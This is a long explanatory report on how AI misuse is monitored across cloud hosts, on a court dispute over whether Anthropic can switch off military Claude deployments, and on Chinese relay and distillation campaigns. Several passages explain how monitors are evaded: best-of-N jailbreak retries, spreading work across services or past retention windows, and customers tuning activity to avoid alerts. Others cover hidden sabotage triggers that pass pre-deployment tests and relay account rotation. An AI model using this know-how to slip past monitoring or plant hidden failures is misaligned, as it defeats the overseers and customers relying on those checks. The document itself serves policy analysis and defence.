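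## Who watches for misuse when the traffic runs through a cloud?

Spotting misuse usually means examining prompts and answers, which the developer may never see when a cloud company runs the service.

### Why checking each request is not enough

The simplest monitor is a classifier that scores each prompt and answer as it passes and keeps no copy. It is compatible with zero data retention, but a persistent attacker can get past it through repeated attempts. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If a filter stops each variant with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is about 95%. Without a record of earlier requests, the filter scores the 300th attempt as if it were the first, whereas a program with access to stored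 traffic could detect one account sending 300 near-copies of the same text, which few honest customers do.

Other attacks may not contain a single forbidden request. In an example quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, OpenAI describes someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security engineer might ask either question for good reasons. Stolen keys cause a similar problem, because a thief's requests may look odd only when compared with the real customer's normal use of the model.

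To catch these attacks, a company has to store the text for a while and link related requests, sometimes across several accounts. That company then holds weeks of other companies' source code, contracts and patient records.

Even then, an attacker can split the work between several services, as a distiller can, so that no single store contains all of it. The attacker can also work slowly enough that some of the work falls outside a 30-day window.

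### What Anthropic requires for its strongest models

Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It calls these Covered Models and has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. Anthropic normally doesn't allow zero data retention for these models, wherever customers access them. Older models such as Opus 4.8 keep their previous terms. The rule didn't affect consumer subscribers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

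Which company stores the text depends on the route. Anthropic stores it for customers of its own API and of Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic says the cloud company stores it on Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform. In Microsoft Foundry, the data retention setting applies to a whole Azure subscription, so a company with zero data retention has to open a separate subscription to use Fable.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations it retains. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags something, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes everything else after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data. It also says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. According to Channel Insider, Anthropic conceded in a risk report that the retention rule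 would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some cases involved credentials stolen from business customers. The argument for keeping the text of requests is sound in principle, but Anthropic doesn't say there how many attacks it found only by comparing stored requests, so an outsider can't tell how much extra misuse this catches.

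### Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock

Before Fable, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* promised customers that the checks were fully automated, that AWS stored no prompts or answers, and that no human read them (April 2026 copy). AWS looked for repeated abuse using the classifiers' scores, which it could also share with developers in anonymised form. It could therefore notice an account that often triggered the classifier, but it couldn't go back and read a prompt that the classifier had missed.

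That changed on 9 June, when AWS launched Fable 5 with its data-sharing setting, "provider_data_share", and the warning that data would leave AWS's boundary. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that AWS added a matching clause to its service terms the same day. The clause required customers of certain Anthropic models to consent to AWS transferring their content and its metadata to Anthropic for abuse detection. A 16 June copy of AWS's *Data retention* again described prompts and answers as "shared with Anthropic" and retained for up to 30 days.

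Anthropic, by contrast, said on its support page in the week of the launch that text from Bedrock would remain in the AWS environment, and Anthropic still said so in July.

AWS changed its own description of data sharing on 1 September, when it launched Fable 5.1. Customers now needed a new setting, "aws_review", under which Amazon's staff do any human review and the text stays within AWS's boundary. AWS said the new model did not require sharing with its developer. ConductAtlas shows that AWS deleted the transfer clause from its service terms the same day.

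Later AWS documents are consistent with Anthropic's version. In a 4 November copy of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from its separate European cloud, AWS wrote that it stores and processes the text itself and does not share it with developers. In a 23 November copy of *Data retention*, AWS called the old sharing setting "legacy" and wrote that Bedrock "does not share your content with model providers today".

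It is still unclear what happened to text customers sent before September. Chris Farris of Securosis, a security research firm, suggested in June that both companies could be right. The text might sit on AWS's storage while Anthropic's software and approved reviewers read it there. That would fit Anthropic's page, but AWS's terms described a transfer. AWS may instead have prepared to share the text and never started. The word "today" in the November document fits either explanation. A company that sent confidential text to Fable 5 through Bedrock in July can't tell from these documents whether anyone at Anthropic could have read it.

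Customers who turned on the old setting can leave it on. AWS would presumably have to restore the clause it deleted before it could use that permission to share their text.

### How Bedrock's retention settings work

AWS arranges the settings from strictest to most permissive, and each model has a minimum.

| Setting | What AWS keeps | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| none | Nothing | Nobody |
| default | Whatever the model's own policy requires | AWS, for safety purposes; the developer does not receive it |
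| aws_review | Prompts and answers for up to 30 days, if the model requires it | AWS's staff, if the model requires human review |
| provider_data_share (legacy) | The same as aws_review | The same as aws_review, since AWS does not currently support sharing |

Fable requires a setting of at least "aws_review". If a customer's setting is "none" or "default", Fable appears as "unavailable" on Bedrock's newer interface, and requests on the older one return an error. The model doesn't run, so no text is stored by accident. A permissive setting also doesn't make AWS keep text from models that don't need it. For example, Opus 4.8 accepts "none", so AWS stores nothing from it even in a project where Fable is switched on.

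A project's setting overrides the account's setting. A hospital could therefore choose "none" for its account and "aws_review" for a single research project, and only that project could use Fable. Project settings work only on the newer interface.

Account settings apply to one geographic region at a time, which customers can overlook. In Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), an engineer got an answer from Fable through a US region on 1 July, but a request through a Tokyo region failed with a message that the "default" mode was not available for the model. The engineer couldn't identify the cause. The most likely explanation is that nobody had changed the setting in Tokyo.

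Under the June rules, when a classifier declined a Fable request and Opus 4.8 answered instead, the answer followed Opus's rules, so AWS did not retain it or share it with Anthropic. The monitor could therefore have lacked the answers to some of the most suspicious prompts.

AWS's November documents differ on how much its staff may read. The 4 November page lets staff review text that a classifier has flagged, while the 23 November page allows review "on any request" for models that require it. Both are exceptions to AWS's promise, described in the previous section, that its operators have no technical means of reading customers' data.

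### What customers objected to

Farris argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its position as a neutral party between companies and model developers. Under the June rules, Anthropic became another company with access to customers' text. Each customer would have to amend data protection agreements, update its list of companies that handle the data and reconsider its legal basis for every use of the model.

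InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* collected similar complaints from Reddit. A German user called the rule "a deal breaker" and expected many European companies to agree. A user with health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the contract that US law requires before a company may handle patient records. The user had one only with AWS. Another user pointed out that Anthropic was keeping the text for safety checks, not for training, which is a different risk.

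Farris also complained that AWS gave security teams no warning, and that anyone with the right key could change the setting for a whole account with one command. The new interface recorded its events under a different name from the rest of Bedrock, so a company's existing alarms could miss the change. AWS provided a policy that blocks the setting across a whole organisation, but Farris reported that AWS hadn't published the instructions when the model launched. A newer version of that policy lets a company accept storage by AWS while forbidding human review, though this also blocks Fable.

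The September change addressed most of the complaints about Anthropic, because AWS now stores and reviews the text. It did not satisfy customers who object to any storage, or remove Farris's worry that US authorities could demand the text under the CLOUD Act, which also covers AWS. Under "aws_review", there may be a month of old prompts to hand over that would not exist under zero data retention.

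The change also made Anthropic more dependent on AWS. If someone finds a new way around Fable's filters and uses it only on Bedrock, AWS has to notice it and tell Anthropic. Amazon's researchers reported one such technique in June, which led to a three-week suspension of the model. AWS's staff also have to judge whether a flagged prompt breaks rules that Anthropic wrote. If they suspect a violation, AWS may email the account holder for an explanation. It can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply.

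### Letting the customer keep the text

Anthropic announced a compromise on 1 September, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It developed the scheme with more than 100 business customers, a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft. EFS divides the work of monitoring as follows:

1. The customer stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud account, for example in Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage.
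2. The customer holds the encryption keys, decides who may open the files and keeps a log of who did.
3. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
4. The alerts go to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't need to have a person read anything.

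Customers can independently choose to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data.

Anthropic's software has to read the text to detect misuse, even when the customer holds the encryption keys. Holding the keys lets the customer log that access and presumably withdraw it. The customer's lawyers may care more that no Anthropic employee needs to see the text, because rules on legal privilege or unpublished financial information often restrict which people may read a document.

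EFS also gives the customer more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated company now has to staff the alert queue itself. A large bank already has staff who look for employee misconduct and know which teams test software for weaknesses, so they may well judge an alert better than a reviewer at Anthropic or AWS could. A smaller company might leave alerts unread for days.

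While customers waited for EFS, Anthropic let eligible companies use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. This is hard to reconcile with its argument for retention. Anthropic had said it could hardly detect the use of stolen business credentials without monitoring traffic over time, yet during the exemption nobody could search the stored traffic of some of its largest customers. The exemption is easier to justify if the concern is deliberate misuse by the customers themselves, since a big bank is unlikely to be planning a cyberattack.

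### What if the customer is the misuser?

EFS suits cases where the customer is the victim. If a thief is using a bank's key, the bank wants to know and can cancel the key at once. The same is true if an employee is misusing the model without the employer's knowledge.

The design is much weaker if the company itself is responsible for the misuse. If a firm that sells hacking services qualified for EFS, it would receive the alerts about its own work and could ignore them. It could also use them to learn which activities the system detects, then adjust its methods until they triggered no alerts. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving a copy or summary of the alerts.

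Anthropic has other defences. It chooses which customers are eligible, and its usage policy, live classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic during the temporary exemption. It can also change or withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. Presumably the same will hold under EFS. But live classifiers mostly check requests one at a time, which is the weakness that stored traffic was supposed to fix. Protection against a dishonest customer therefore depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic checks applicants, and its announcement doesn't give the criteria.

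When a company builds a product on Claude, its customers might misuse the model, and the company might not want to lose their business by investigating. The temporary exemption covers only internal applications, but Anthropic lets the companies behind some products offer it to their eligible business customers under separate terms. Anthropic is working on similar support for EFS.

### OpenAI's version

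OpenAI previewed a comparable system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic announced EFS. By default, OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and answers. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention. The two companies therefore differ less than Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) suggests by contrasting PSP with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

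OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that compare related requests while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to store the text on its own machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In either case, OpenAI's staff can't read the text, even after the system flags it. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review.

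PSP differs from EFS most clearly in who gets the alert. Under PSP, the customer receives the full details, but OpenAI also receives the category and severity of the suspected misuse and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. This prevents a dishonest customer from keeping every alert to itself. OpenAI may still struggle to judge an alert without reading the text, particularly if the customer is a security company whose honest work looks like an attack. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can share the relevant text and appeal.

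OpenAI has also reserved stronger powers. With written notice, it can stop a particular customer from using certain models with zero data retention. It may then keep that customer's text in encrypted logs on machines it manages, where automated systems can check it but people normally can't. If it needs to investigate or prevent what it calls "severe risk activity", it can move the customer to Safety Retention, which allows its staff to read text that classifiers have flagged. These powers address dishonest customers more explicitly than anything in Anthropic's announcement of EFS. But the customer learns from the notice that OpenAI is looking more closely, so a careful one might stop or move elsewhere.

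### How the clouds monitor OpenAI's and Google's models

On Bedrock, AWS monitors OpenAI's commercial models less closely than Fable. It keeps only traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically. Eligible customers can ask for zero data retention. The automated checks could catch someone who sends hundreds of variants of a dangerous prompt, provided the classifier flags most of them. They would probably miss an attacker who divides a project into ordinary questions, because AWS wouldn't keep those questions to compare.

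Microsoft polices misuse of OpenAI's models on Azure, while Anthropic watches for misuse of Claude. When a company buys both Claude and GPT through Foundry, neither Microsoft nor Anthropic sees everything the company is doing.

Google can monitor Gemini in its own cloud without involving another company. For Claude on Google's platform, Anthropic's support page doesn't specify whose staff review flagged conversations, Google's or Anthropic's.

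| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who runs the detection | Who gets the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable, bought from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Fable on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Fable with EFS | The customer | Anthropic | The customer |
| OpenAI's API, zero data retention with PSP | The customer | OpenAI | The customer; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
| OpenAI's models on Bedrock | AWS, flagged text only | AWS | AWS |
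| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |

### What was available by December 2026

EFS reached its first customers in late November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) described it on 25 November as a public beta. Non-business subscribers remain under the June retention rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

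OpenAI had planned to start rolling out PSP in September. By 23 November its documentation listed PSP as an option for zero-retention customers, who must first set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. The documentation covers OpenAI's own API, so a customer who uses GPT through Azure or Bedrock is still subject to the cloud company's monitoring.

Bedrock was further behind. On 4 November, AWS still described customer-held keys and storage under EFS as plans. Its temporary exemption for eligible customers ends on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. Unless AWS has customer-controlled storage ready by then, those customers will have to let AWS store their traffic, switch to another route or stop using Fable.

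## Can a developer switch off a model that others are hosting?

A developer may want to withdraw a whole model when monitoring reveals a problem that nobody can fix quickly. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including those who bought them through a cloud company. In a legal dispute the same year, Anthropic said it had no way to switch off the copies of Claude that the US military was using.

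### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after both models launched, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using them. US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would probably not have been enough. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

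An API key identifies an account, which usually belongs to a company. Anthropic may know where that company is based and who pays the bill, but not the citizenship of every employee who uses the key. It knows even less when a request comes through a router or another company's product, as the claims adjuster's did, or through Bedrock, where the customer's account is with AWS.

How the withdrawal worked depended on who ran the models. Anthropic could stop serving them through its own API, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry by refusing requests. In Foundry, both models run only on machines that Anthropic operates, so Anthropic could cut off access without Microsoft's help, although Microsoft may have had to update its catalogue.

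AWS runs the model on Bedrock, so AWS had to stop the requests itself. Google presumably had to do the same on its Agent Platform. Neither company would have needed to delete the weights, because a cloud service can reject requests for one model while running others. Bedrock already rejects requests for Fable when a customer's retention setting is too strict for it. Their copies of the weights therefore probably stayed on disk throughout the suspension.

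Fable returned after about three weeks. Anthropic could restore its own services once it was free to do so, but AWS and Google each had to switch the model back on. Bedrock customers also needed the right retention setting in each region.

The suspension is good evidence that a model can disappear from several clouds at once when every company cooperates, but weaker evidence that Anthropic could make an unwilling host stop. AWS and Google are American companies and would have been giving foreign nationals access through their own services, so they presumably had their own legal reasons to comply. The hosting contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether AWS must disable a model whenever Anthropic asks, or how quickly. OpenAI may have less power over its models on Azure, since Microsoft has its own licence to them and runs them independently.

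Amazon hosts Claude, has invested in Anthropic, and employs the researchers who reportedly found the way around Fable's safeguards that led to the suspension. It earns money when customers use Claude on Bedrock and gains as an investor when Anthropic does well, so its financial interests mostly favoured not disclosing the flaw. But it also develops its own models and was preparing to sell OpenAI's more widely, so a suspicious competitor could see a motive for disclosing it. Although the flaw was found by one host, the suspension also cut off customers of two rival clouds.

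### Claude on the military's networks

Claude Gov is a group of models that Anthropic makes for national security users. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic delivers the models to the department or one of its main contractors, and partner companies' platforms run them, including on classified networks.

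Judge Rita Lin described this arrangement in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She based her account of the technology largely on sworn statements from two Anthropic executives, which the government did not rebut.

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that monitor for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the safeguards consist only of a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block an answer or change how the model behaves.

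The usage policy for the department limits it only by contract. Lin wrote that Anthropic "is incapable of enforcing it technologically" and cannot directly see how the department uses the model. By January 2026 the policy allowed much that Anthropic forbids elsewhere, including offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. If an officer had tried to use the model for either, it might have refused, because the effects of Anthropic's training stay in the weights, but no system at Anthropic would have detected the attempt.

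Anthropic therefore had to learn about the model's use from other people. One of its executives questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Anthropic gave the appeals court press reports that identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the court's opinion. The government did not point to any step Anthropic had taken to stop the use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that the company did not object to it.

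Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, swore that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. Anthropic also told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". A deployed model is a fixed set of weights, so to update it, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The department and its cloud provider test the new model on prompts that imitate real tasks, and they must approve it before it replaces the old one. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback, but it doesn't run or supervise the tests.

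### How the dispute began

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not believe Claude was safe for either. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

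Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

The main justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a sworn statement on 17 March, he said Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off.

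In his next statement, a week later, he did not repeat that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They said the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to fail or misbehave.

### Lin's ruling

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because disputes under one of the laws go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Lin heard the challenge to the other designation and the wider bans.

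Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no back-door access to deployed models. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. As for poisoned updates, she noted that the department tests each version before using it and decides when to install it. The government gave no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability Anthropic introduced, and it had no concrete reason to think Anthropic planned one.

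The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that this means covert acts, not openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. Michael's email to Anthropic the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal, supported her view that the government's fear of sabotage was not genuine.

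Lin set aside the designation and ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything else. Anthropic lost some of its claims against particular agencies and its claim that the president had exceeded his powers. The department could still stop buying Claude through ordinary procurement.

### The appeals court's ruling

In April the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It told both sides to explain how Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" they reached the department. Jones Walker, a law firm, pointed out that Lin had found in an earlier order that Anthropic couldn't affect a deployed model. The firm argued that if the appeals court read the evidence the same way, the technical case for the second designation would fail too.

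The hearing in May suggested otherwise. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as worrying that "the model is still unpredictable". Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered the kill-switch argument by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department would need those versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

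The majority could reach this result partly because the 2018 law it applied is broader than the one in Lin's case. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive. On that reading, a developer that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks can be a supply chain risk.

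Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court also relied on Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once kept Claude from doing what government users asked. One case occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Lin's order, the agency was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident shows that training can limit what a government user gets from Claude, but it is weak evidence that the military's version would fail in the same way.

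The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a detailed review of how each contractor used Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", and so refers to deliberate subversion through deception. In her view the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

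| | Lin's ruling, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act |
| Who can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert sabotage | No |
| Anthropic's control over the model | None after deployment; the department can test and refuse updates | Continues through the training of each new version |
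| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans set aside | Designation upheld |

Both rulings can stand because the laws differ. The government had argued this before the appeals court ruled, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the two courts disagree about why the government acted, which does not depend on the wording of either law.

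On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had separately appealed Lin's preliminary order of March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

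Unless the full court intervenes, the department and its contractors can't use Claude for the department's work. The designation doesn't stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers.

### Are new versions a form of control?

The majority was right that a developer keeps some influence over a customer who needs its next model. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. A customer that kept the June version would have been two versions behind by December, and its rivals might have had the newer ones. The D.C. Circuit had already noted in its April order that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates.

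But Anthropic couldn't use this influence to switch off the model and interrupt an operation that had already begun, the risk Michael's memo had warned about. If Anthropic withheld the next version, the old one would still work. If it trained the next version to refuse more military tasks, the department's tests would probably reveal the refusals, and the department could reject the update.

Hidden sabotage is harder to rule out. Tests show how a model responds to the prompts the testers tried, so a model trained to fail only on a rare phrase might pass them all. Lin found that the government had offered no evidence against its own tests. That was a good reason to rule against the government, but it doesn't prove that the tests would catch a skilled saboteur. Lin also pointed out that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip something into an update. The risk is therefore a reason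 to test every supplier's models more thoroughly, and a reason to exclude Anthropic in particular only if Anthropic is less trustworthy than the others.

If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw in a version of Claude Gov, the same arrangement would prevent it from withdrawing that version, though it could warn the department and offer a replacement. Google would have the same problem with a copy of Gemini on an air-gapped network.

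### Who could order a stop, and who could carry it out?

In June, every request to Fable went to Anthropic, AWS or Google, and the company that received it could refuse it. Claude Gov can answer requests without anything from Anthropic, so Anthropic cannot stop the model by refusing requests.

A developer could switch off a hosted model if loading it required something the developer controlled, such as a key. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a machine needs a key each time it loads the encrypted weights. If the developer controlled the key service, it could refuse to release keys for a withdrawn model. Machines already running the model could continue until they restarted, so the shutdown would be slow. It would also work only if the customer had no unencrypted copy of the weights. A military customer would probably reject this arrangement for the reasons in Michael's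 memo.

The government's legal powers were much stronger than Anthropic's in both disputes. In June it ordered Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, and Anthropic complied by shutting out everyone. On the military's networks, Anthropic had only its contract to rely on. It could have complained about a breach or gone to court, but only after finding out about the breach.

Federal agencies, by contrast, could stop using Claude without Anthropic's help. Within days of Trump's order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks.

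The military moved more slowly, with the Department of War giving its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Hegseth's announcement said Anthropic would continue to serve the department for up to six months, and Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. So even if Anthropic had been able to switch off the military's copies, doing so could have exposed it to prosecution.

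## How do resellers and stolen accounts get round access rules?

A developer can refuse service only to customers it recognises. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, yet in 2026 it repeatedly found Chinese AI companies using Claude on a huge scale through accounts opened under false names or stolen from other customers.

### How a relay works

A relay resells access to a model without the developer's permission. Relays that serve customers in China often go by the name "transfer stations". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, has enough detail to follow the process:

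1. The operator opens thousands of accounts under false identities and pays with fake or stolen cards. It may add API keys stolen from real companies.
2. It disguises where the accounts are. One pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which pass traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from ordinary households.
3. A customer sends a prompt to the relay, whose software picks an account and forwards the prompt under that account's name.
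4. If the developer bans the account, the software switches to another and the operator opens a replacement.

In a February 2026 blog post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic described "hydra clusters", networks of accounts that spread requests across Anthropic's own API and third-party clouds so that no single ban shuts them down. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed AI companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. The company that receives a request, which on Bedrock is AWS, sees a valid account and a plausible prompt.

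Relays charge a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They can presumably afford to because stolen keys cost them little or nothing and several people can share a flat-fee monthly subscription. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described bulk purchases of premium subscriptions for teams of developers to share. Some relays also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies.

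Anthropic found that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, had set up its own relay through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The relay sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own.

People also use relays for other kinds of misuse. Anthropic traced most of the Claude accounts behind a group of fraudulent dating apps to Chinese proxy networks.

### The campaigns against Claude

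In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer. In September it reported further campaigns by seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
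| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total; ran its own relay |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total; bought saved conversations |

The February total averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer who uses Claude every day could easily reach. Individual prompts didn't look suspicious either. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Variations on such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

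DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. It also had Claude grade answers against criteria, so that the grades could guide the training of another model. MiniMax focused on coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic caught that campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

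The campaigns grew after Anthropic exposed them. In a letter to two US senators on 10 June, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). The September report attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba from May to July. If the two counts are comparable, at least 122 million of those exchanges came after 5 June, though Anthropic may have later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

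Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests rival companies were buying from the same relays.

### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic said it had attributed each of the February campaigns to a company "with high confidence" by matching internet addresses, request metadata and the servers the traffic passed through. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their platforms. Data from the Moonshot requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It also compared the timing of the MiniMax traffic with that company's public product plans.

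Anthropic described this evidence without publishing it, so outsiders can't check the matches. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because these companies compete with it and it used the campaigns in the February post to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

Other developers report similar attacks, which makes the overall account more credible. Google found more than 100,000 prompts intended to extract Gemini's reasoning, according to The Hacker News. OpenAI has accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. In September the three US agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and called distillation the "critical core" of their development strategy.

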